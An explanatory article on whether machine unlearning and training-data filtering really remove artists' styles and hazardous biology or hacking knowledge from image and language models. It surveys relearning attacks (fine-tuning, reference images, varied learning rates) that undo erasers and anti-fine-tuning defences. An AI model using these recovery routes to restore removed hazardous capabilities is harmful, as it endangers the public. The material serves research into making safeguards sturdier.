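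Showing an image generator a reference picture is the closest equivalent for an artist's style, and it requires much less of the user. Rutkowski's paintings are online, and a user can supply one to show his colours, light and brushwork without understanding how he achieves them. An attack called RECALL optimises an image to accompany the prompt. In Li, Liu and colleagues' tests, it recovered the target 85.6% of the time against ESD and 90.8% against UCE, again averaged over six targets. These figures don't separate the image's contribution from that of the weights.

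If an artist objected to the use of their paintings in training, a developer who removes that data has done what the artist asked, even if other people later put a reference picture in a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues exclude such requests from their argument for this reason. If the artist objects to imitations, the problem remains that users can still make them from a reference picture, although finding and uploading a painting takes more effort than typing a name, and a hosted service can check uploads. An eraser could not solve this problem by making the model match one never trained on the artist's work, since a sufficiently capable model of that kind could also copy from the reference picture.

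## Recovering the target by further training

In 2023 the CivitAI user Lykon restored Greg Rutkowski's style to Stable Diffusion by training a LoRA add-on. Training can add new information to a model or bring out what is already there, and in this case the results would look much the same either way. If Stability AI left Rutkowski's paintings in the training data, as its founder's account implies, the add-on may only have reconnected his name to a style the model could already produce. But it may instead have taught the model the style from example pictures, which it could have done even if the model had never seen his work.

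If further training on harmless text is enough to bring hazardous knowledge back, unlearning has done almost nothing to hinder an attacker. If the attacker has to supply the hazardous text, they need to have found it already. This difference matters a great deal for hazardous knowledge but hardly at all to an artist who objects to imitations. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to control what goes into the extra training.

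### Comparing with a never-trained model

The most direct control is to give a never-trained model the same extra training. Let $\theta_U$ be the unlearned model and $\theta_R$ the never-trained one. Write $A(\theta, D)$ for a model after fine-tuning on some data $D$, and $s$ for its score on the target. Then

$$\text{recovered} = s\big(A(\theta_U, D)\big) - s\big(A(\theta_R, D)\big)$$

Any gain in the never-trained model must come from the new training or from what it could work out from its other knowledge. Only the unlearned model's additional gain comes from knowledge that was still in its weights.

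Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues ran this comparison in *From Dormant to Deleted*, using image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and tried to make a network unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network trained without those 500 still recognised about half of them, because it had learned from other aeroplanes. Unlearning lowered the original network's accuracy on the 500 to about 50% too, which looks like complete success. They then continued training on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. With many unlearning methods, accuracy on the 500 rose to nearly 100%, while the network that had never seen them stayed at about 50%. The difference of roughly 50 points was therefore recovered from the original training rather than newly taught.

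Using unusual pictures was important because a network recognises typical aeroplanes even if it was never trained on those particular pictures. There would be little to unlearn or recover with typical ones.

Siddiqui and colleagues also found that the unlearning methods that best resisted recovery had moved the weights furthest from their original values. New methods designed to increase that distance were even more resistant. TAR, which simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during unlearning, added no resistance in these tests.

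Large models cost too much to retrain for such a comparison, so tests on them need a substitute for the never-trained model.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger proposed a test of whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. They had language models unlearn sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the exact years of different events, then retrained each model on some of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help with the year of another, so the retraining can't teach the model the test answers and can only get it to try to answer. If the information is gone from the weights, accuracy on the held-out facts should stay low.

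Accuracy recovered to about 88% of its level before unlearning. That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because lucky guesses count as correct on multiple-choice questions. For example, a model that started at 70% would end at about 62%. Corrected for guessing among four options, it would have known 60% of the answers before unlearning and 49% after further training, or about four fifths as many. That is still far more than it could recover if unlearning had removed the facts.

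The test depends on the facts used for further training being independent of the facts used for testing. A few facts about Harry Potter might let a model infer others, and a rise in its score would then be weak evidence that it had retained them. Hazardous knowledge is connected in the same way, so the questions need to be split carefully between training and testing.

For one of the sets, however, retraining did not bring the unlearned facts back, so unlearning seems to have removed them from the weights. This set paired invented people with random birthdays, which the model had learned through fine-tuning rather than in its original training. Retraining did bring the birthdays back with an early version of the set, which by mistake gave some names two different birthdays, but not after Deeb and Roger corrected the error. This result is a problem for benchmarks such as TOFU, which also test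 facts about invented people that a model has recently learned through fine-tuning. A method that succeeds on those may fail on knowledge from the original training, which includes hazardous knowledge.

It isn't clear why the birthdays were easier to remove. The model may store each random birthday separately because it is unrelated to anything else the model has learned, but exact years are nearly as arbitrary, and further training recovered those.

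### Training on text without the answers

An attacker may not have any of the target, so Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried related text instead. They had Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B unlearn WMDP's hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts, then fine-tuned the models on paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles. They made sure no paragraph directly answered a test question. To test the models, they asked 70 WMDP questions without the answer options and had another language model score the free-form answers from 1 to 10. In one case, the average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after the fine-tuning.

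That is a striking recovery, but the scores measured how good and relevant an answer was, not whether it was correct. Gradient ascent often reduces a model to gibberish, and training on almost any sensible text might help it write coherently again. Some of the rise from 1.27 to 6.2 could therefore come from more fluent English rather than recovered knowledge of biology. Łucki and colleagues' result with ten unrelated examples is less open to this doubt because it came from multiple-choice questions with fixed answers.

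Hu and colleagues' test on copyrighted text is also more convincing, because the further training used none of the book's text, so the model could not have learned the exact wording from it. They trained Llama-2-7B until it had memorised an excerpt from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, then had it unlearn the excerpt. They gave it the first half of each of 15 short passages and measured how closely it reproduced the second half. After further training on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, the model's completions moved markedly closer to the original wording.

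An artificial example from Hu and colleagues partly explains how this happens. They trained a model to memorise long lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then had it unlearn the lists. They then trained it on the beginnings of the lists, cutting each one off at "Anthony" so that the model never saw "Mark" again. The model still began to produce "Mark" after "Anthony". Unlearning methods of this kind lower the probability of every word in a text, given the words before it, but they don't necessarily break the association between one word and the next. Once the model can produce the first word again, it may also produce the second.

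The strength of the association made a large difference. When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the longest retraining recovered it in every test. With three appearances the rate was 23%, and with one it was zero. The content of the retraining text mattered too:

| Text used for retraining | How often "Mark" came back |
|---|---|
| Lists ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| Women's names in English | 20% |
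| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| No retraining | 0% |

If real knowledge behaves like this, hazardous biology should be easy to recover, because it has many associations with ordinary biology. Developers cannot restrict access to ordinary biology text, and scientists who fine-tune an open model for medical research will use a lot of it.

Recovery was more complete for some methods than others. With RMU, Hu and colleagues could easily restore the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but they couldn't get it to complete sentences properly. A high multiple-choice score after relearning may therefore make the model seem more useful to an attacker than it is. Longer unlearning also made recovery harder in their tests on invented authors and on Harry Potter.

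### Van Gogh without any Van Goghs

Artists' styles can come back in the same way. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* with an attack they call DiMRA (diffusion model relearning attack). They started from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 50 styles, erased Van Gogh's style with six methods, and continued training only on pictures in the other styles. They then asked for pictures in Van Gogh's style and counted a success whenever a classifier ranked Van Gogh among its top three guesses. Picking three of the 50 styles at random would succeed 6% of the time.

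Immediately after unlearning, the classifier detected his style in at most 2% of the pictures. The table shows the highest share it detected during the 10,000 steps of further training, for each length of unlearning.

| Unlearning method | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating Concepts | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| ESD | 100% | 98% | 91% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 100% | 98% |
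| SalUn | 78% | 39% | 9% |
| Scissorhands | 60% | 35% | 12% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% | 1% |

About 400 steps of further training were enough to undo the first three methods. There was no comparison with a model that had never been trained on Van Gogh's work, but pictures in other styles could hardly have taught the model what "Van Gogh" means, so the link between his name and his style must have survived the erasure.

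Yuan and colleagues suggest that most methods push the weights away from their original values without bringing them to another stable set of values. Part of the training is meant to disrupt the target, and another part keeps the weights close to the original so that other pictures don't get worse. When the disruption stops, ordinary training moves the weights back toward their original values. This fits Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that models further from the original resist recovery better.

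DiMUM, Yuan and colleagues' own method, trains the weights to converge on a replacement style. It pairs prompts for Van Gogh with Abstractionist pictures and trains on them in the normal way until the model has memorised the new pairing. After 5,000 steps of this training, more than 90% of the pictures generated from Van Gogh prompts stayed in the Abstractionist style throughout the attack.

But 5,000 steps is a quarter of the 20,000 that taught the model all 50 styles, so the saving over retraining is smaller than with most erasers. The model's FID was also higher than SalUn's (48 against 41), so its pictures had moved further from the ones it was supposed to preserve. DiMRA only tests whether the old name works again. A model that has firmly relearned "Van Gogh" as Abstractionism could still hold his brushwork in its weights and produce it in response to some other word, as Concept Inversion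 showed with earlier erasers.

DiMRA also shows how a target could return by accident. If a company erases an artist with ESD or Ablating Concepts and then trains the model on new licensed pictures by other people, that routine update might undo the removal, and nobody would notice unless they prompted the model with the artist's name again. A hobbyist could accidentally do the same by training the model to draw better dogs.

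### Restoring a style on purpose

Most people who want to restore an erased style will train the model on pictures in that style. Li and colleagues, who designed the CeFlune eraser and the IVO attack, tested how quickly this works. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, then trained a LoRA add-on for each erased model on Van Gogh imitations generated by the original model. They prepared 2,000 pictures, but each run lasted 100 steps with one picture per step, so no add-on was trained on more than 100 of them.

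With CeFlune, the share of pictures free of Van Gogh's style fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps of further training and to zero after 100. With ESD, UCE and two other methods, the share ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. Only AdvUnlearn kept most pictures free of the style, with the share falling from 92% to 72.5%.

CeFlune collapsed under further training even though it had resisted IVO better than any other eraser in the same paper. Evidently an eraser can be hard to defeat by searching for inputs and still be easy to undo by training.

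AdvUnlearn's result is probably due to which parts of the model were changed. AdvUnlearn alters the text encoder, while the add-ons altered only the attention layers of the denoising network. Each add-on therefore had to learn Van Gogh's style from embeddings that the encoder had been trained to make unhelpful. Someone with the weights could train the add-on for longer or replace the encoder with the original one, but the experiment tested neither.

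This test measures how much further training it takes to restore a style, but it cannot show whether the style was still in the model. A hundred imitations of Van Gogh might well teach his style to a model that had never seen his paintings. Li and colleagues did not run the same training on such a model for comparison. They present the quick recovery partly as a convenience for developers who later want a style back.

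The same difficulty affects *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025), but its scores help to resolve it. Liu and Zhang erased five painters' styles with ESD and used CLIP similarity to measure how well each model's pictures matched a description of the style. The average fell from 0.219 to 0.093. They then used DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator a new subject from a small set of pictures, and the average rose to 0.666. For Caravaggio, the score went from 0.226 in the original model to 0.971 after DreamBooth. If the training had only restored what ESD suppressed, the scores should have returned to about their original levels, so much of the increase must come from the new pictures. The scores are also very high for a comparison between a picture and a phrase, and may partly reflect close copying of the examples.

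Liu and Zhang also ran ESD's training in reverse, so that the name pulled pictures towards the style instead of away from it. This needed no example pictures and brought the average to 0.217, almost exactly the original level. The result may not be pure recovery, because the formula they give seems to take its noise predictions from the original model, although elsewhere they describe the signals as internal to the erased one. If the original model supplied them, the training copied the style from a model that still had it.

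DiMRA is therefore better evidence that erased styles remain in the weights. The LoRA and DreamBooth tests better show what a determined user can do in a few minutes.

### Defences and the choice of learning rate

Several groups have tried to make a released model hard to retrain. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten such defences and unlearning methods against ordinary fine-tuning on WMDP's biology data. They used five learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and no earlier method resisted fine-tuning at all five. The table shows a selection of the results. An attack counts as successful if the model reaches 60% on WMDP's biology questions.

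| Method | Score before the attack | Result at the lowest rate | Steps to pass 60% at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20% | Passed 60% after 120 steps | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | 46 |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | 66 |
| Filtered training data | 41% | Not reported | 126 |
| No defence | 48% | Passed 60% after 93 steps | 10 |

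TAR's row shows how a defence can look sound in a limited test. At the lowest learning rate, further training recovered almost nothing in 510 steps, but at five times that rate the figure passed 60% after about 126 steps. TAR had done well in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, but a defender has to choose which attacks to simulate, while an attacker can keep adjusting the settings.

The experiment shows that an attacker who already has suitable biology data can get past all of these defences. It doesn't show that all the knowledge was still in the weights. Even the undefended model rose from 48% to above 60%, so the fine-tuning must have taught it some of the answers, or at least how to handle the questions. The model with filtered training data, which came from a different base model, also passed 60%, although it had originally seen much less hazardous biology.

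Rosati and colleagues then built their own defence, SpecDef, from an explanation of why learning rates matter. Suppose that a single weight is at distance $w$ from its best value and that the loss is $\frac{L}{2}w^2$, where $L$ is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the distance to

$$w' = (1 - \eta L)\,w$$

With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.1$ and a curvature of $L = 5$, each step halves the weight's distance from the minimum. With $L = 100$, the same rate multiplies that distance by $-9$, so the weight overshoots further each time and training breaks down. The attacker has to lower the rate below 0.02 to train at all. SpecDef increases the curvature so much that any learning rate low enough to avoid this breakdown produces changes too small to survive the computer's rounding.

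SpecDef greatly enlarges some of the numbers that determine what a layer does and adds another layer that cancels the enlargement. If one layer multiplies a signal by 10,000 and the next divides it by 10,000, the model's answers stay the same, but a tiny change to the weights during training now has an enormous effect. In the language-model tests, attacks at all five learning rates broke the model within about ten steps. SpecDef also worked on Stable Diffusion. LoRA training restored Van Gogh's style to an ESD model within ten passes through the training pictures, even when the model was protected by IMMA, an earlier defence for image models. With SpecDef, the style had not returned after 50 passes.

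However, SpecDef only interferes with training and leaves any knowledge in the weights intact. The interference isn't specific to the target, so fine-tuning the model for a harmless purpose would break down in the same way. Many people choose open weights so that they can fine-tune them.

Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training to any model protected in this way, and that the resources needed grow only in proportion to the model's size. They regard such defences as useful against accidental or casual misuse but not against skilled and motivated attackers. By that standard, SpecDef is better suited to stopping hobbyists who retrain image models than the attackers who concern a biosecurity team.

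Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, argue that curvature alone is not enough. Their method, BECON, also tries to place the released model on a plateau, where the loss on harmful data is nearly flat and gives training little sense of direction. A rough estimate shows why the combination could help. If the gradient has size $g$ and the curvature in its direction is $L$, the most that one well-chosen step can reduce the loss is

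$$\frac{g^2}{2L}$$

With $g = 1$ and $L = 100$, the reduction is 0.005. Lowering the gradient to 0.1 makes it another hundred times smaller. BECON estimates both quantities with little enough computation to work on large language models. Nguyen and colleagues report that it makes unlearned models more resistant to relearning while largely preserving their usefulness and their ability to learn harmless tasks.

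BECON was not one of the ten methods Rosati and colleagues tested, so their results don't refute it. But a plateau describes only the area around the released weights, and an attacker who trains for longer or with a different method may reach a region where the loss is steeper. BECON needs testing by people trying to break it, over as wide a range of settings as in the tests that defeated earlier methods.

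### The cost of teaching the target again

An attacker doesn't have to recover anything from an unlearned model. They can teach it the target afresh, or get the target from another model. The cost of obtaining the target is therefore

$$C = \min(C_{\text{recover}},\; C_{\text{teach}},\; C_{\text{elsewhere}})$$

Better unlearning raises only $C_{\text{recover}}$. Once that is higher than either of the others, further improvement makes no difference to the attacker.

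For an artist's style, $C_{\text{teach}}$ is very low. Liu and Zhang restored an erased object, a cassette player, with about four minutes of DreamBooth training on a single consumer graphics card. Image models have already learned a great deal about light, colour and brushwork, so they need only a few examples to learn a new combination. Anyone who wants to imitate Rutkowski can find enough of his paintings online. Even if Stability AI had removed all his pictures and retrained the model from scratch, Lykon could probably have made much the same add-on. It is therefore unreasonable to expect an eraser to keep a style out of an open model permanently, since leaving the style out of the training data wouldn't do so either.

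A defence such as SpecDef could raise $C_{\text{teach}}$ for one model, but then $C_{\text{elsewhere}}$ becomes the deciding term. Copies of earlier versions of Stable Diffusion still circulate, and hobbyists can add a style to any of them.

Hazardous knowledge is harder to restore than an artist's style, mainly because the training data is harder to assemble. The computing needed may be modest. In Rosati and colleagues' test, the model with filtered training data needed 126 steps to pass 60% at the highest learning rate, while the unlearned models needed between 20 and 66. Anyone with a few graphics processors could still manage the longer run. A few paintings are enough to teach a model Rutkowski's style, but a few documents would not cover everything involved in making a biological weapon. Someone would have to find a large body of specialist text, judge which parts are correct, and notice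 what is missing.

Real removal therefore offers much more benefit for hazardous knowledge than for an artist's style. If a model only hides the knowledge, further training on general biology articles may bring some of it back, and a novice can find those articles. If the knowledge is gone, the novice first has to assemble the specialist material, which takes close to the expertise they wanted from the model. An expert team may already have that material, so removal would slow it down less.

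The third term also applies to hazardous knowledge. If people can download a comparable open model that has the same knowledge, removing that knowledge from one model protects very little, however thorough the removal.

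## Leaving the material out of training

A developer who hasn't trained a model yet can use data filtering, which means leaving the target out of the training data instead of trying to remove it from the model later. Perfect filtering would produce a model that was never trained on the target, which is the standard researchers use for unlearning. But the developer has to find the target among hundreds of millions of documents or pictures, far more than people could check by hand.

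### Filtering whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove the kind of biology that WMDP covers. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a higher-quality mixture with much more science.

Their filter worked in two stages:

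1. A language model extracted technical terms from the research papers in WMDP's biology forget set. This produced a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data, and about 92% of the web documents passed in this way.
2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous biology. The program removed those that scored above a threshold.

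The strong version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later mixture. The weak version treated the web documents the same way but used the classifier on the later mixture, so it removed only 5% of that. Running both stages on all the data would take 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model.

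O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on two versions of WMDP's biology questions. One kept the multiple-choice format but left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other scored each answer separately, so the model couldn't compare the options. Guessing would give about 25% on either version. The last column is the average score on four tests of general ability.

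| Training data | Biology, with options | Biology, without options | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when they couldn't compare the answer options. They lost almost no general ability. But the unfiltered model didn't know much of this biology either, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a leading model.

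The stronger evidence for filtering comes from further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through all 24,453 papers in the forget set, which took about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. For comparison, they protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text much as RMU does. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards of this kind. When the extra training used only ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. We would expect this if the unfiltered model still had the knowledge and the filtered models had never acquired it.

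The 10,000-step figure applies to one kind of attack at one learning rate. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, a model trained on filtered data failed after far fewer steps at a high learning rate. The scores aren't directly comparable, because O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that are easy to guess, but the number of steps a filtered model can withstand evidently depends heavily on the attacker's settings.

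O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large number either. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The first version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The team expects the training text to be harder to get. WMDP was already expensive to build, and a set of genuinely dangerous documents would need more expertise still. The quality of the text also matters. In the team's attacks, the weakly filtered model learned less from 80,000 documents that their own filter had thrown out than from the same amount of text in the WMDP papers.

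O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make models misinformed about biology, not just ignorant of it. They used a language model to rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed the results into the later stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the models' scores, possibly because text that merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

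### Giving a filtered model the missing facts

Shumailov and colleagues had argued that a model could use removed knowledge if a user put it in the prompt, and O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one.

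Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped this, because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

This weakness matters most when a model can search the web on its own. The first version of the paper points out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model may add little. That is true of looking up a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can find, understand and combine several papers, which a test with one abstract per question doesn't measure. O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible advantage in this weakness for hosted models, since a company could train a model without the hazardous biology and connect it to a database of that biology only for trusted users.

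### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard each document as a whole. A long article about a footballer might include two sentences on how surgeons repair a ligament, and a developer who wanted to keep medicine out of a model would have to discard the whole article or leave those sentences in the training data.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. A classifier labels every token in the training data, and the model learns only from the ones that don't belong to the target:

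$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $m_t$ is 0 for target tokens and 1 for all others. In the football article, the model would train on everything except the sentences about surgery. In this version, those sentences are still context for the text that follows, so the model might learn something from them. A second version therefore also replaces each target token with a placeholder, which hides the target completely but leaves gaps in the text.

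Their models were too small to have any dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as the target and tried to preserve biology. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. To measure the effect, they took a filtered model's error in predicting medical text and asked how much computing an unfiltered model would need to reach the same error:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}}$$

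For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token filtering. After full training, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. It scored at about chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Its free-form answers to common health questions were correct a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

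Token filtering was also about ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. Surprisingly, it made refusal training work better, although earlier work on toxic language had suggested that a model needs some familiarity with bad material to learn to decline it.

The slowdown increased with model size, which is encouraging, but it compares each filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size. Larger filtered models still predicted medical text better than smaller ones, though they improved less with size than unfiltered models did. A 7,000-fold slowdown also protects less when the developer has a huge computing budget, because a small fraction of that budget can still train a useful model.

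### Confining the knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Every filter misses something, and a larger model can learn more from what slips through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, try to make the missed documents do less damage. Their method, selective gradient masking or SGTM, keeps the hazardous text in the training data but steers what the model learns from it into a reserved set of weights. Call these $\theta_{\text{forget}}$ and the rest $\theta_{\text{retain}}$. A classifier sorts the data into three groups, which the training program handles differently:

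- When the text is clearly hazardous, the whole network makes the prediction, but the program sets the gradient for $\theta_{\text{retain}}$ to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
- When it is clearly harmless, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- When the classifier is unsure, the program trains all the weights in the usual way.

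After training, the developer sets $\theta_{\text{forget}} = 0$, and whatever the model stored there is gone.

A hazardous document that the classifier fails to label can change any of the weights. The method relies on most of that update going to the reserved weights, which already handle the subject and so contribute most to the prediction. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the gradients in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the material to keep out. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 hidden units in each layer. As they left more of the Spanish stories unlabeled, the model soon learned Spanish under ordinary filtering but learned much less of it under SGTM.

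They then trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed biology. SGTM needed 6% more computing than normal training to reach the same level on other subjects. To see how well the removal held, they fine-tuned each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost it:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
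| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

SGTM therefore held up as well as the strictest filter, without the model losing three neighbouring subjects. However, both experiments used very small models, and learning to predict an encyclopedia's biology articles is very different from learning to make a pathogen.

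### Modules for trusted users

Deleting the reserved weights also removes the knowledge for people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), that gives each hazardous subject its own removable module. Each module consists of a few extra neurons in every feed-forward layer, with separate modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to make predictions, but the training program updates the module more often than the general weights. A company could then run the model with the virology module for a vetted laboratory and without it for everyone else.

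Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The general training data was 16 billion tokens, and each subject had only about 40 million. Deleting a subject's module made the model nearly as bad at that subject as one trained without the data, and about as hard to retrain. But an unlearning method called MaxEnt lost nearly all of its effect under the same fine-tuning.

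GRAM mainly saves training runs. To offer versions with none of the four subjects or with any one of them, a company that relied on filtering would need to train five models, while GRAM needs one. Users may also need several subjects together. GRAM's four modules can each be on or off, which gives $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and the model did as well on virology with all four modules on as with only the virology module on.

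Training one filtered model and then a LoRA add-on for each subject is simpler and did almost as well as GRAM in most of the tests, but the add-ons interfered with one another when several were active. GRAM also did better when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. Filtering and LoRA then treated the unlabelled text as harmless, so the general weights learned the hazardous subjects. GRAM kept more of that knowledge inside its modules, as SGTM had done with Spanish.

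Roland and colleagues removed those labels at random, but a real classifier's mistakes would follow a pattern. It might miss nearly everything in an unfamiliar language, or every discussion that avoids technical terms. They list such errors as an open question, along with how to turn a model of this kind into a chatbot, since they tested only how well it predicts text. Their largest model had 5 billion weights, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, had not used the method in its products when they published it in July 2026.

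The modules protect a hosted model, where the company decides which ones to load. A developer would have to delete the modules before releasing the weights openly.

| Method | Cost | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Under 1% of training compute | 6.9 billion weights |
| Token filtering | A small fraction of training compute | 1.8 billion |
| SGTM | 6% more compute for the same general ability | 254 million |
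| GRAM | One training run in place of five | 5 billion |

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the skill of hacking

These research models are far smaller than the ones that worry governments. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried leaving material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion weights, before releasing it openly. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data, but not general coding, from both the training text and the tasks used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

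Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of hacking skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how the test works. It uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

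| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security data and by 47.7 points without it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained when the data was left out.

Allowing three attempts may make the cuts look less effective than they were. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, scores of 90.5% and 81% would correspond to about 54% and 43% on a single attempt. But a model that could break into real software on 43% of its attempts would still know a good deal about hacking.

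The obvious explanation is that exploiting a flaw mostly requires understanding code. Programmers have most of the skills an attacker needs if they can follow how a large program uses memory, notice where it goes wrong, and keep testing until something works. Moonshot could not remove the material that teaches these skills from the training data without giving up the coding ability it was selling. Maier reports that nobody tried to train the model to hack, and that its hacking skill grew as Moonshot scaled up the later stages of training.

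But the experiment doesn't fully isolate general coding skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, so the new model started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. K3 could solve only a third of the tasks with that knowledge, so the later training must have either taught the model new skills or made it better at applying what it knew. To distinguish these two possibilities, Moonshot would have to train a model without security data from the beginning, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology.

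Neither Maier nor AsiaOne describes a test of fine-tuning the released model on hacking tasks. OpenAI ran such a test before releasing gpt-oss. The version of Kimi without the cuts, which scores 90.5%, gives a rough idea of the result because its training included security data. An attacker who concentrated on hacking alone might get a higher score. Suitable practice material is also easier to get for hacking than for biology, since disclosed software flaws are public and a computer can check whether an exploit worked. The more basic problem is that the released model already scores 81% without any fine-tuning.

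Moonshot said it did not want its open release to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By the company's own figures, the release's cyber capability stayed below that of DeepSeek's open model, so Moonshot may have met that aim without coming close to removing the skill.

The contrast with biology fits a distinction in *Deep Ignorance*, where O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data, but fails for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, that don't depend on particular facts. Hacking a program is a skill rather than a tendency, but it also doesn't depend on a few special documents. Much of the biology in WMDP's questions does, because nobody can work out from general principles which mutations a particular laboratory observed. Designing a pathogen would take reasoning as well as facts, and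 a test of factual questions can't show how much of that reasoning remains after filtering.

### Openly licensed pictures and artists' opt-outs

The most thorough way to filter an image generator's training data is to include only pictures whose licences allow it. In 2023 Aaron Gokaslan, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues did this with CommonCanvas, a family of models trained on about 70 million photographs with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. Most of the photographs had no useful captions, so the researchers used another AI model to write new ones. People who compared the results found the largest model's pictures about as good as those of Stable Diffusion 2.

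Bogen and colleagues found that a CommonCanvas model could still draw something close to Mickey Mouse. Visitors to Disney's parks photograph the character and share their pictures under open licences. They have the right to license their photographs but not Mickey himself. A filter that checks only the photograph's licence lets these pictures through, so the model still learns what he looks like. The captions may have helped, because the captioning model had learned from ordinary web data and could connect names with faces.

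Mickey is an extreme case because he appears in so many holiday photographs. Most living painters' work would probably be much harder to reproduce from a collection like this one, but it could still get in through a photograph of a mural, a poster on a bedroom wall or a fan's copy.

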